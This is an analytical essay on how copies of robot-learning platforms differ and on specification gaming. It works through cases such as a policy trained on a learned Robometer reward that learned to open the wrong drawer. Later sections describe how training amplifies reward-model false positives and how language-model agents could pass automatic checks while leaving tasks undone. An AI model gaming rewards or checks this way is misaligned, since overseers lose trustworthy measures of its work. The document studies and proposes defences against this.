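Five teams trained Open Ants at the Malaysian winter school, but nobody published a comparison of their robots. The builders of three other platforms did compare copies. Average performance was usually similar across copies, although the largest data set also shows clear differences between individual machines. The researchers were studying how well robots learn and were not looking for exploits, but some of their measurements would have revealed one.

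### Two D'Claws sixty miles apart

*ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes two robots designed for reinforcement learning on hardware. D'Claw is a hand with three fingers and nine motors. It costs about $3,500 and takes four hours to build. D'Kitty has four legs and twelve motors, costs $4,200 and takes six hours to build. D'Claw learns to hold a pose, turn an object to a given angle and keep an object turning at a steady speed. D'Kitty learns to stand, face a given direction and walk to a target. The robots had trained for about 14,000 hours by the time the paper appeared.

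Two laboratories 60 miles apart built the robots from the published instructions, with no visits and only a few emails to clear up details. Each then trained a D'Claw from scratch with SAC, the algorithm that Lupu and colleagues later used on the Open Ant. In a Google blog post also called *ROBEL*, Ahn and Kumar (2019) report that the two hands learned at a similar rate and reached the same final performance. The researchers also took policies trained on one D'Claw and ran them on others. They therefore tried both retraining and copying, the two tests that help locate the cause of an exploit.

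The evidence is limited. Ahn and colleagues present the results as graphs and don't give the size of the gap between sites or the number of runs behind each curve. The graphs show how close the robot came to its goal, so two hands could score alike while moving quite differently. The published D'Kitty training was all in simulation, so the comparison covers only one of the two designs.

According to maintenance records, the two sites broke motors at similar rates per hour of training, but one broke a larger share of its motors. The first site broke 19 motors in about 9,000 hours and the second broke 10 in about 5,000, so both lost roughly two per thousand hours. The first site had bought 150 motors and the second only 40, so they broke 13 and 25 percent of their motors, respectively. To decide which comparison is fairer, one would need to know how long each motor ran.

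### Reward, success and strain on ROBEL robots

ROBEL's software measures success separately from the reward and counts how often a joint nears the end of its range, moves too fast or draws too much current. Ahn and colleagues found that policies could solve a task and still break these limits often. They did not compare the counts between sites, so it is unclear whether the two hands were under similar strain.

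D'Kitty's walking task is a good example of why the separate success measure matters. At each step, the robot earns 1 point for being fully upright and up to 2 for facing the goal, and loses 4 for each metre between it and the goal. It gets a bonus of 5 if it is within half a metre of the goal *or* facing it, and another 10 if both are true. A robot that stands still facing a goal 2 metres away therefore earns

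1 + 2 − 8 + 5 = 0

points per step. A fall costs 500 points and ends the episode. Suppose a policy reaches the goal in half its attempts, earning 400 points each time, and falls in the rest. (The 400 is invented, and the calculation is not from the paper.) Its average return is (400 − 500)/2 = −50, so standing still scores higher even though it never succeeds. In longer episodes, the robot could collect more at the goal and walking would pay. Ahn and colleagues report no such failure, but their success measure would reveal one immediately, because it would fall from 50 percent to zero as the reward rose.

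### Two REPLAB cells with different arms

*REPLAB* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a cheaper platform. A WidowX arm hangs upside down inside a frame about the size of a small cupboard, below a camera that also measures depth. A complete cell costs about $2,000, and an undergraduate with little robotics experience assembled one within three hours, starting from a ready-made arm. The team's cells made more than 100,000 grasp attempts without a major breakage.

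When Yang and colleagues built a second cell, they adjusted its camera until its picture lined up with the first cell's, so that the same formula could convert image positions into arm positions in both cells. At 25 test points, the formula was off by an average of 0.87 centimetres in the first cell and 1.52 in the second. The gripper opens to 3 centimetres, so they considered the difference tolerable.

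The arms also differed. When told to move across the floor of the cell, one covered 87 percent of the commanded distance and the other 95 percent. Without correction, arms sent to a point 20 centimetres from the origin would stop at 17.4 and 19.0 centimetres. The software divides each command by the arm's own factor, so it sends them to 23.0 and 21.1 centimetres instead. The cells therefore agreed partly because each had its own correction, which a policy that controlled the motors directly would bypass.

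In the main comparison, each cell tried three times to clear 20 toys from its floor in up to 60 grasps, and the results were very similar. It is unclear whether the team tested a neural network trained on earlier grasps, as described in the text, or a simple geometric rule, as described in the graph's caption. The difference matters because the rule needs no training data, whereas Yang and colleagues expected a learned model to need about 4,000 new grasps, or a day and a half of data, to work under unfamiliar lighting.

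Agreement between cells would not have ruled out an exploit. After each grasp, the arm holds its gripper up to the camera, and a trained classifier can label the attempt as a success or failure. If the classifier mistook an empty gripper in some position for a full one, failed grasps ending in that position would be rewarded in both cells. Counting the toys left on the floor would reveal the error.

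### Running code on robots in Tübingen

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen kept its TriFinger robots in one place and let other people use them remotely. Each robot has three fingers, with three motors per finger, and pushes or lifts a cube inside a round arena while three cameras track the cube. In *Real Robot Challenge*, Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues (2021) describe competitions on eight of these robots in 2020 and 2021. They argue that copies built by separate laboratories take a lot of work to maintain and inevitably differ a little.

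A team submits code, and a scheduler runs it on a robot chosen at random. The system records every command, sensor reading and camera image, and the team can download the recordings to improve its policy. In 2020, the seven teams that qualified in simulation used about 250 hours of robot time. The organizers published data from 10,278 episodes.

For most of the 2020 tasks, the error at each step was

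½ × (horizontal distance / 39 cm + vertical distance / 10 cm),

and the score was minus the sum of these errors over two minutes, or 120,000 steps. A cube that stayed 3.9 centimetres to one side of its target and 1 centimetre too low would have an error of 0.1 per step and a score of −12,000. The hardest level also counted errors in the cube's orientation. At the end of each phase, the organizers ran every team's code on several robots with the same set of targets. They multiplied the average scores for the four levels of difficulty by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and added them up.

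This score has no extra penalty for dropping the cube. In 2021, when the target moved every few seconds, the winning team used reinforcement learning. Its policy dropped the cube more often than the runner-up's hand-designed controller, but it moved faster and recovered quickly. Bauer and colleagues describe this as a strategy an engineer would probably not have found. It was a good solution to the task as they had set it, but it would be specification gaming if the goal were to carry something fragile.

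Another 2021 task, in which robots had to arrange 25 dice in a pattern, had a more obvious weakness. The error was the number of pixels in the three camera images that showed dice outside the pattern, so a robot could reduce it by hiding dice behind its fingers or piling them up in one part of the pattern. No team solved the task, and Bauer and colleagues report no attempts to reduce the error in these ways. The recorded finger positions and video would have shown any such attempt.

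### How much individual TriFingers differ

The best measurements of how copies of the same robot differ come from Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*. They took policies trained in simulation and ran them on six TriFingers to collect data for other learning algorithms. The best policies succeeded in 92 percent of pushing episodes and 66 percent of lifting episodes overall. Success rates differed significantly between robots, but were at least 80 percent for pushing and 60 percent for lifting on every robot.

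These differences are unlikely to be chance. With 3,840 pushing episodes divided evenly among six robots, each robot would have 640, and the standard error of a 92 percent success rate would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 640) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

A gap of several points between robots would therefore reflect a real difference between them, even though the institute had cleaned off the dust beforehand and took any robot that failed a self-test out of service. The published data include each robot's identity, so other researchers can look for the causes.

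Gürtler and colleagues also tested newly trained policies on a robot that had supplied none of the data. They found no significant difference and concluded that the policies could handle unfamiliar units. All five algorithms did better at pushing on the new robot, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The robot itself may have been easier, or it may have had easier targets, because the software in these evaluations chose each robot's targets from its identity number. Giving every robot the same targets would separate the two explanations.

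Policies from different training runs also performed so differently on the real robots that the team tested 20 and kept the best to collect data. A laboratory that compared one policy on its own robot with another policy on someone else's could easily mistake a difference between training runs for a difference between robots.

### Simulated and real rankings

*Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation* (Funk, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) compares three controllers from the 2020 competition. Position control drives the fingertips straight towards their targets. Motion planning first works out a path along which the grasp should hold. Impedance control makes the fingers behave as if springs were pulling them towards the cube. Two separate experiments on real robots tested all three in their basic form. The table gives the average distance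 in centimetres between the cube and its target over 20 trials of each.

| Controller | Simulation | Real robots, first experiment | Real robots, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | 0.25 | 1.43 | 0.50 |
| Motion planning | 0.35 | 2.15 | 8.47 |
| Impedance control | 0.55 | 4.07 | 1.60 |

The most accurate controller in simulation was also the most accurate on the real robots, but the other two swapped ranks between the real experiments. Motion planning never dropped the cube in simulation but dropped it in 40 percent of the real trials in the second experiment. Funk and colleagues give no results for individual robots, so the change between experiments could come from the robots, the targets or chance.

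The controllers had ranked differently in the competition, with motion planning first and position control second. Funk and colleagues attribute this partly to the winning team's more reliable way of turning the cube before picking it up, which they left out of their own experiments. Ranking whole entries can therefore be a poor way to tell which part of an entry worked.

Results in simulation also did not reliably predict how well learning algorithms would do on the real robots. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues tested five algorithms that learn only from recordings, without trying anything on the robot. With recordings of expert lifting, AWAC succeeded 75 percent of the time in simulation, and two others succeeded 64 and 47 percent of the time. On the real robots, AWAC succeeded 24 percent of the time and the other two 27 and 29 percent, respectively. Another algorithm, CQL, succeeded in 3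 percent of simulated pushing episodes and 54 percent of real ones. The algorithms learned from simulated data for the simulated tests and from real data for the real ones, so these differences reflect the training data as well as the test.

*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 competition, in which teams also had to learn from recordings. The team with the best lifting score in simulation came second among the prize-winners at the comparable task on real robots. The organizers ran the control loop themselves and gave teams only scores, statistics and video, which made it harder for teams to tamper with a test but also to investigate odd behaviour. The competition was unlikely to produce new exploits because the policies did not learn by trial and error on the robots.

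### A higher reward with fewer successes

The TriFinger benchmark contains a mild conflict between reward and success. With x for the distance in metres between the cube and its target, the reward at each step of the pushing task is

4 / (e^(30x) + 2 + e^(−30x)).

The reward is 1 when the cube is exactly on target and still 0.82 when the cube is 3 centimetres away, although an episode counts as a success only if the cube ends within 2 centimetres of the target. The lifting task applies the same formula to each corner of the cube and also requires roughly the right orientation.

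On lifting data that mixed expert and weak behaviour, the algorithm IQL had an average return of 827, compared with 633 for the algorithm CRR. But IQL succeeded in only 11 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent for CRR. In the recordings, IQL often brought the cube close to the target but not close enough to succeed. If success is the true objective, then in Skalse and colleagues' terms, switching from CRR to IQL raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This result is only suggestive, because the difference in success is small compared with the variation among the five training runs. Still, a laboratory can find such conflicts with measurements it may already have.

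The success rate also depends on when a laboratory measures it. The expert policy reached the lifting target at some point in 87 percent of episodes, but was at the target at the end of only about two thirds. Gürtler and colleagues counted success only at the end of an episode, because a robot can push a cube through its target by accident.

### Copies in many laboratories or one shared set

A shared set of robots gives every user the same cameras, lighting, software and maintenance. It also makes repeated tests cheap for people who have no robot. But random assignment averages out only the differences between robots, because they all share a building. Suppose the room and the individual robot each shift a policy's success rate, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Averaged over eight robots in one room, the remaining uncertainty is

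√(25 + 25/8) ≈ 5.3 points.

With eight copies in eight rooms, it is √(50/8) = 2.5 points. Adding more robots to the first room would hardly reduce it. A study confined to that room could also miss an exploit like Layzell's radio.

Copies in separate laboratories expose such effects, but make them harder to explain. If only one laboratory finds an exploit, the cause could be its room, its robot or the way somebody assembled it. Remote users, by contrast, cannot examine the machine. The TriFingers' fingers sometimes got stuck, and Funk and colleagues could only suggest friction as a likely cause. A stock centre avoids some of these problems by sending the same worms to everyone, but nobody can send eight TriFingers to every laboratory that wants them.

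Remote access attracted outside users. Bauer and colleagues' paper includes competitors from 12 institutions, while the published comparisons involve two sites for ROBEL and two cells for REPLAB. It is unclear how many other laboratories built those robots or whether any still use them. The Tübingen institute was still offering access to its TriFingers in 2023, but it is unclear whether it still does. More recent evaluation systems mostly use commercial arms.

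### Remote and distributed testing since 2025

*Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, still lists variation across sites and days among the obstacles to reproducible tests on real robots. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) try to use this variation. Seven universities tested seven general-purpose policies on the same model of arm, a Franka Panda. An evaluator chooses any task and scene, runs two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, and records which did better and why, without knowing which policies are running.

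Comparing policies in pairs removes much of the effect of the room. If a dim laboratory lowers both policies' scores by 10 points, the difference between them stays the same. It does not help if dim light harms only one of them. To combine the results, RoboArena starts from a standard model in which each policy has an ability θ, and policy A beats policy B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

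A policy that is ahead by 1 therefore wins about 73 percent of the time. Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty, because when two policies both fail a very hard task, the result is little evidence of which is better.

RoboArena collected 612 comparisons, and also ran all seven policies on every task to obtain a reference ranking from 4,284 episodes. For the same number of episodes, RoboArena's ranking matched this reference better than conventional testing on a fixed set of tasks did. This suggests that varied conditions can improve a ranking, but it does not measure how well results from different universities agree. *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that RoboArena's open-ended design makes it difficult to vary one factor at a time, which researchers would need to do to find the cause of an exploit. A ranking can also hide an exploit that every policy uses, although an evaluator's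 written comments might mention it.

*RoboColosseum* describes an earlier project, RB2, that combined rankings from several laboratories instead of comparing their raw scores. Atreya and colleagues note that RB2 required each laboratory to retrain the policies, which limited it to a few settings. The retraining would be worth the effort for research on exploits.

Other groups have returned to central testing. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), from the companies Dexmal and Hugging Face, present a large-scale evaluation on real robots in *RoboChallenge*. *RoboDojo* (2026) requires every policy to run on three models of arm through an official remote system. Testing on different models shows whether a result generalizes to other hardware better than testing on any number of identical arms, though one operator still controls the tests. Teams that publish a score on the *RoboDojo* leaderboard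 must also release the exact policy they used so others can try to reproduce the result.

*AutoEval* (2025) automates testing with two public cells that score policies and reset the scene around the clock. They use WidowX arms, as REPLAB did. The automated results closely match those of human-run tests, which is good evidence that the scoring works for ordinary policies. This match would be weaker evidence for a policy trained on the automated score, because training could favour movements that the software scores incorrectly.

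## Low-cost SO-101 arms and learned rewards

The SO-101 is a desktop robot arm that costs far less than a TriFinger or even a REPLAB cell. TheRobotStudio designed it and its predecessor, the SO-100, with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anyone can download the plans. The arm works with LeRobot, Hugging Face's free software for recording demonstrations, training policies and running them on robots.

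### Price, parts and shared data

The arm has five joints and a two-finger gripper, each driven by a $14 servo motor. TheRobotStudio's *Standard Open Arm 100* lists the parts for one arm at $121.94, not counting the 3D-printed pieces. A pair costs $229.88. Most owners record demonstrations by moving the second arm, called the "leader", by hand while the first arm copies it.

A test station costs more than the arm alone. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compares seven policies on a small group of these arms, prices an arm with three cameras, clamps and a small computer at $359. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a $1,050 kit that adds a depth camera, a light box and a set of objects. Neither price includes the larger computer that runs the policy.

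By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, *LeRobot*, 2026). The newsletter *You can reproduce the whole robot now* reports that the total passed 58,000 in 2026. In October 2026, Hickok sampled 976 of these datasets at random and found that 57 percent came from an SO-100 or SO-101 (*SO-101 Bench*, 2026).

Most of these datasets are tiny. In Cadene and colleagues' figures, the two arms account for 9,126 datasets but only 136,809 episodes, about 15 per dataset. The Franka Panda, an expensive research arm, has 588 datasets with about 1,600 episodes each. Many people own an SO-101, then, but they mostly record a few demonstrations of their own and do not repeat each other's experiments.

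The SO-101 is becoming a standard more or less by accident, as the fruit fly did after entering laboratories as a cheap animal for students. Hickok lists four benchmarks from 2026 that test policies on physical SO-101s, each with its own tasks and camera positions. Researchers therefore use the same robot but still lack a shared platform, which would also include the task and the operating instructions.

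### How much SO-101s differ

SO-101 arms can differ in many ways depending on who builds them. TheRobotStudio supplies small test pieces for checking a 3D printer's accuracy, but it also lists two servo versions, one nearly twice as strong as the other, and six wrist-camera mounts. Laboratories also make their own changes, such as the silicone tape inside the gripper and the custom raised base described in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026).

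The servos are imprecise. In *Feetech STS3215 servos has around 1 degree real backlash*, GitHub user brnikita reports a bench test in which the servo's shaft turned freely by about 1 degree, twice what the manufacturer specifies. Under a heavy load, the servo missed its target by 1.8 to 2.6 degrees. At 30 centimetres from the joint, an error of 1 degree shifts the arm's position by about 5 millimetres, and an error of 2.6 degrees shifts it by about 14. The test appears to cover a single servo, so it does not show how much servos vary.

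Calibration can add a larger error. Hugging Face's *SO-101* guide tells builders to put each joint in the middle of its range and then move it by hand from one end to the other. In Huang and colleagues' setup, the software uses these readings to scale every command. If a joint can turn 200 degrees but the builder moves it through only 190, the software will scale commands down by 5 percent, and a 60-degree movement will cover only 57 degrees. When Huang and colleagues added random calibration errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the arm no longer lined up with objects and did not complete its tasks. They gave no counts for this test.

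They also had a newcomer build a second station at another location and ran four policies there without retraining them. The table gives success rates on the ten standard tasks.

| Policy | Original station (%) | Second station (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 21 | 22 |
| SmolVLA | 29 | 28 |
| π₀ | 32 | 32 |
| π₀.₅ | 53 | 54 |

The agreement is impressive, but each figure for the second station comes from only 50 attempts. For π₀.₅, the standard error of the difference between stations is about 8 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

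Getting similar results at the two stations also took careful matching of the lights and cameras. When Huang and colleagues moved the wrist camera 2 centimetres to the left, π₀.₅'s success rate at folding a towel fell from 100 to 40 percent. Switching off the light box cut ACT's success rate at the same task from 60 to 7 percent. Results from two laboratories that chose different camera mounts from the official list could therefore differ much more than the results from these two stations did.

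An arm also changes as its motors heat up. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a policy lifted an object in every trial while the motors were cool, in 75 percent of trials when the shoulder was above 50°C, and in 70 percent when the wrist was hot too. Each condition apparently had 20 trials. brnikita's servo reached 60°C after 50 minutes of constant motion and passed its 70°C limit after about 110 minutes. The arm may therefore be noticeably worse at the end of a two-hour training run than at the start.

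### Tasks that suit the arm

The SO-101 is best at moving small objects slowly around a table. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) lists grasping, sorting, packing and insertion among its abilities. Hickok allows 30 seconds to move one object. Because the arm has only five joints, it often cannot hold its gripper at a chosen point and a chosen angle at the same time. *CaPtain* (2026), which analyses 52 episodes on a real SO-101, attributes most of the physical failures to this limit and to small errors in camera calibration. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, no policy pushed a cable into a clip, and the best policy succeeded in 48 percent of attempts across all 12 tasks.

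Most policies for the arm learn by imitating demonstrations, and all four physical benchmarks rely on demonstrations. Imitation can fail in many ways, but the policy has no reward to exploit. So although the arm's popularity has produced a lot of data, almost none of it is about specification gaming.

### Rewards from camera images

LeRobot also supports learning by trial and error. Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* describes a method in which the user trains a classifier on a few demonstrations to recognize success in camera images. The classifier's output becomes the reward. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over to correct it when it does something unsafe. Cadene and colleagues cite near-perfect success on difficult tasks after one or two hours of this training on real robots.

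A learned reward is convenient because an ordinary table has no sensor that registers whether a cube is in a box. Users can avoid training their own classifier by using a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text. One such model, Robometer, was trained on more than a million robot recordings and scores a robot's progress from a video and an instruction. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* announcement, the software now includes Robometer, so any SO-101 owner can use it as a reward.

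### How training finds false positives

A reward model makes a false positive when it scores a failure as a success. Suppose a policy is learning to put a cube in a box, and a classifier scores the last camera image of each attempt. In 5 percent of early attempts (an invented figure), the gripper stops by chance with the cube in front of the box, so the cube appears to be inside. The simulated claw that only seemed to grasp created a similar illusion. After each round, the policy learns to imitate the attempts that the classifier scored as successes.

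| Outcome | Share at first (%) | Scored as success (%) | Share after one round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in the box | 10 | 90 | 61 |
| Cube in front of the box | 5 | 80 | 27 |
| Any other failure | 85 | 2 | 12 |

In the first 100 attempts, the classifier scores 9 + 4 + 1.7 = 14.7 as successes. Four of these show the cube in front of the box, so that outcome has a 27 percent share in the next round.

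Before the policy is trained, the classifier correctly classifies 93 percent of attempts and scores only 6 percent of failures as successes. After one round of training, it scores 57 percent of failures as successes. The classifier has not changed, but the policy now produces many more of the kinds of failures it misclassifies. The real success rate also rises from 10 to 61 percent, so tracking that number alone would not reveal the problem.

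Improving the classifier on ordinary failures would not help. If it never scored one as a success, the cube would end up in front of the box in 31 percent of attempts after one round instead of 27 percent.

In later rounds, the outcome that scores higher gains on the other. With these numbers, real successes slowly replace the exploit. If the classifier instead accepted the exploit 95 percent of the time, the exploit would gain on real success in every round and become more common than it after 13 rounds.

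### A policy that opened the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-documented case on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3 rather than an SO-101. The task was to open the middle drawer of a set whose upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues first trained a policy without a learned reward, then continued its training in simulation with Robometer's score as the reward. For comparison, they also trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measurement of whether the middle drawer had opened.

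In simulation, training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong (upper) drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. With the simulator's measurement as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Each result combines five runs.

They then ran the policies on the real arm without further training. The table gives the results of 120 attempts in each condition.

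| Reward | Opened the middle drawer (%) | Failed by opening the upper drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's measurement | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because in most failures the robot accomplished very little. Training therefore rewarded the policy for replacing those failures with attempts that opened a drawer, whether it was the right one or the wrong one.

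Luo and colleagues express this as a formula. Let r be the score and β the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour. Under ideal training, the share of an outcome changes to

new share = old share × (average of e^(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of e^(r/β) for all attempts).

When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. An exploit can therefore become more common even if it scores no higher than real success.

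The usual test of a reward model would have missed the problem. It asks how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and Robometer's result was a respectable 0.85. But wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17 percent of the failures. Against those, successes scored higher just 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and against the rest about 91 percent of the time:

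0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

A second task supports the explanation more strongly, because Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore another cube. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube only when that cube was in the favoured position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent. In the other two arrangements tested, they fell from 18 percent to zero.

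The physical evidence is narrower because the policies learned the exploit in simulation and were then run on the real arm, which tests whether the exploit transfers but not whether a policy would learn it on hardware. Wrong-drawer failures differed by 14 points between the two rewards, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25. In videos of the real arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's attempts. Training on the real arm would therefore probably produce the same failure, but Luo and colleagues did not try it.

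People could also disagree about how bad the result is. The policy trained with Robometer opened the right drawer more often than the starting policy. If every failure is equally bad, training helped, though less than it could have. If opening the wrong drawer is worse than doing nothing, as it might be with a drawer full of medicines, training may have done more harm than good. A laboratory has to decide how bad each kind of failure is before it can say whether the true return fell.

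### Evidence from other systems

There appears to be no published case of a policy exploiting a learned reward on a physical SO-100 or SO-101. People who have tried reinforcement learning with these arms often began in simulation. *Real-World RL for Manipulation with HIL-SERL on LeRobot SO-101*, for example, describes 16 hours of simulated training before an attempt at sim-to-real transfer.

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) describes four kinds of reward hacking in models that generate videos of robots, rather than in physical robots. In some videos, blur or shadows hid physical errors. Others had little motion, simplified backgrounds, or movements that broke the laws of physics. One video with errors hidden by blur or shadows still scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. The paper reports that scores stayed within a narrow range during training, so these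 examples are better evidence that the scoring had flaws than that the models discovered those flaws through training.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a clearer failure. An agent was trained to assemble a nut with only a vision-language model's score as its reward. The score rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly fail as reward models in this way, giving high scores when there is little real success. The paper's own specialized model more often failed by giving scores too flat or noisy to learn from, which wastes time but is easier to notice.

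Reward models also make such errors with real robots. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that should have put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. A policy could exploit these errors, but the examples do not show that one did.

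### Corrected images, human checks and extra cameras

Luo and colleagues largely removed the drawer exploit by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, their software returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and rendered the scene again. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8 percent with this reward and 24.2 percent with the original, while success was about the same. The method needs a simulator during training, so it would not work for an SO-101 that learns on a real table.

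Before training on a real table, people can check a reward model by watching one batch of the starting policy's attempts, labeling the failures by type and comparing the scores. If one type of failure scores above average, training will probably make it more common. This check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, though they made two of the predictions after training.

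The check also takes little time. The batches contained between 120 and 512 attempts, while a full training run had 5,040. *ArmnetBench v0.1* estimates that a person needs about 10 seconds to reset the scene and score an attempt. At that rate, 512 attempts take about an hour and a half and 5,040 take 14 hours. The main weakness is that a person can label only the failures that the starting policy already produces, so the check would miss an exploit that first appears halfway through training.

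Li and colleagues use a different safeguard for generated videos. A model first describes the video without being given the task, so the instruction can't influence the description, and then compares the description with what the task required. The score combines task completion, physical realism and image quality. By this formula, a realistic, sharp video of a complete failure would earn 0.3 out of 1, so a separate rule sets the reward to zero whenever the task has clearly failed.

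Extra cameras could reduce exploits that depend on a single viewpoint. *SOLE-R1* lists incomplete views among the common causes of scoring errors, but nobody appears to have measured how much a second camera reduces exploitation. A second camera would not fix the wrong-drawer error, because the drawer was in plain view and Robometer's score didn't account for which drawer the instruction named.

### Vision-language-action models and language-model agents

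Many robots now run much larger models than the policies in these experiments, including vision-language-action models such as SmolVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers train them on recordings from many robots, and users then adapt them with their own demonstrations.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. Hickok cites a September 2026 comparison on the *RoboDojo* benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra commanded the gripper's movements directly and ranked above all 40 entries from public policies. In other work Hickok cites, leading models controlling physical arms directly were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish tasks within a practical number of actions.

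Hickok tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on a simulated SO-101. It succeeded in 35 percent of episodes when it commanded the arm step by step, and in 67 percent when it wrote programs to control it. When its programs left the grasping to Galaxea 0.5, a vision-language-action model, it succeeded in 85 percent, compared with 53 percent for Galaxea 0.5 alone. On a real SO-101, the combination succeeded in 29 of 45 episodes and Galaxea 0.5 alone in 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

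Exploits by small policies are informative about these systems when a developer trains both on the same reward. The wrong drawer scored well because of how Robometer works, so any model trained on its scores would have the same incentive. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, led to the same failure. A language-model agent could also inherit an exploit by using a smaller policy, such as a grasping model, that someone had trained with a flawed reward.

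The rate at which a small policy finds an exploit is much less likely to carry over to a more capable one. Training mostly amplifies what a policy already does, and a capable model may almost never open the wrong drawer to begin with. Suppose the policy in the cube example starts with 60 percent success and leaves the cube in front of the box in 0.1 percent of attempts. After one round of training, it still leaves the cube there in less than 0.2 percent of attempts. But Luo and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively, so longer training could bring out exploits that a small policy would never find.

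A language model can also game a specification without training on the robot, for example by writing a program that satisfies an automatic check but leaves the task undone. Researchers can learn little about this from small policies trained by trial and error, because those policies never read the instructions for the check. To study it, they would have to give the language model control of the arm, tell it how they will score the result, and separately measure what it does to the objects on the table.

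## Designing a shared study from these cases

The physical cases so far lack data on the share of training runs that find an exploit, which is the figure laboratories would most need to compare. Layzell ran his search 20 times but did not report how many circuits became radios, and Bi and D'Andrea did not count CyberRunner's shortcuts. The eight cases do suggest how a shared study could measure this share and which mistakes to expect.

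| Case | What was standardized | What still varied | What the standard made possible | Bias it introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Mapping strains, food, bottles | Stocks with the same name | Gene maps that other laboratories could check | Strains bred to give clean ratios |
| Nematode worm | The N2 strain, later whole procedures | Stocks, batches, individual lifespans | Complete charts of cells and nerves | Laboratory mutations that looked like traits of the species |
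| RoboCup | Robot model, rules | Software, floors, wear | Direct comparison of walking speeds | Effort went into walking and winning |
| Evolved circuits | Chip model, score | Individual chips, temperature, nearby equipment | Exact copies of a circuit on other chips | Testing on one chip favoured circuits that relied on its quirks |
| CyberRunner | Toy maze, published design | Motors, calibration | A cheap machine that anyone can copy | One maze determines which shortcuts exist |
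| Open Ant | Body, reward, simulator | Computers, wear, dust, cables | Repeated learning from scratch on hardware | Sturdy parts hide harm |
| ROBEL, REPLAB, TriFinger | Building instructions, or one maintained set | Individual robots, rooms | Policies copied or retrained on other units | Corrections and shared rooms hide differences |
| SO-101 | Plans, servos, data format | Assembly, camera mounts, calibration | Tens of thousands of shared datasets | Mostly imitation, with no reward to exploit |

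In several rows, the bias comes from the same choice that made the standard useful. The Open Ant's toughness, for example, lets it keep learning but also hides careless learning. Researchers therefore have to decide, for each part of the experiment, whether to fix it, vary it on purpose or just record it.

### Measuring exploits and harm

Each laboratory should save policies at regular intervals during a run and measure each policy's proxy and true returns. On the Open Ant, the proxy return comes from the webcam used to compute the reward. A second camera, with its own markers and software, could measure how far the robot actually walked, as long as its readings are never used in training.

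A policy has clearly learned an exploit if it has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than an earlier policy in the same run. This applies Skalse and colleagues' condition within a single run. The test misses agents that exploit the reward from the start, because their true return never rises and so cannot fall. The study therefore also needs a list of the behaviours that count as exploits, written before training, and control runs with a corrected reward.

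A separate measurement can still be wrong. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes several measurement errors from training one simulated humanoid. During training, the robot's measured foot lift was 61 to 69 percent of the target. When Bora switched off the random variation used for exploration, the policy did not lift the foot at all. The earlier readings came from random ankle movements that tipped the robot onto its toes. Laboratories should therefore test saved policies with exploration switched off.

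Averaging caused another error. The humanoid's hip missed its target by 59 degrees, about 1 radian, but the average error over all joints and the whole movement was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. This was below the training program's limit of 0.25, so the robot qualified for harder versions of the movement. Recording the largest error as well as the average would have exposed the failure.

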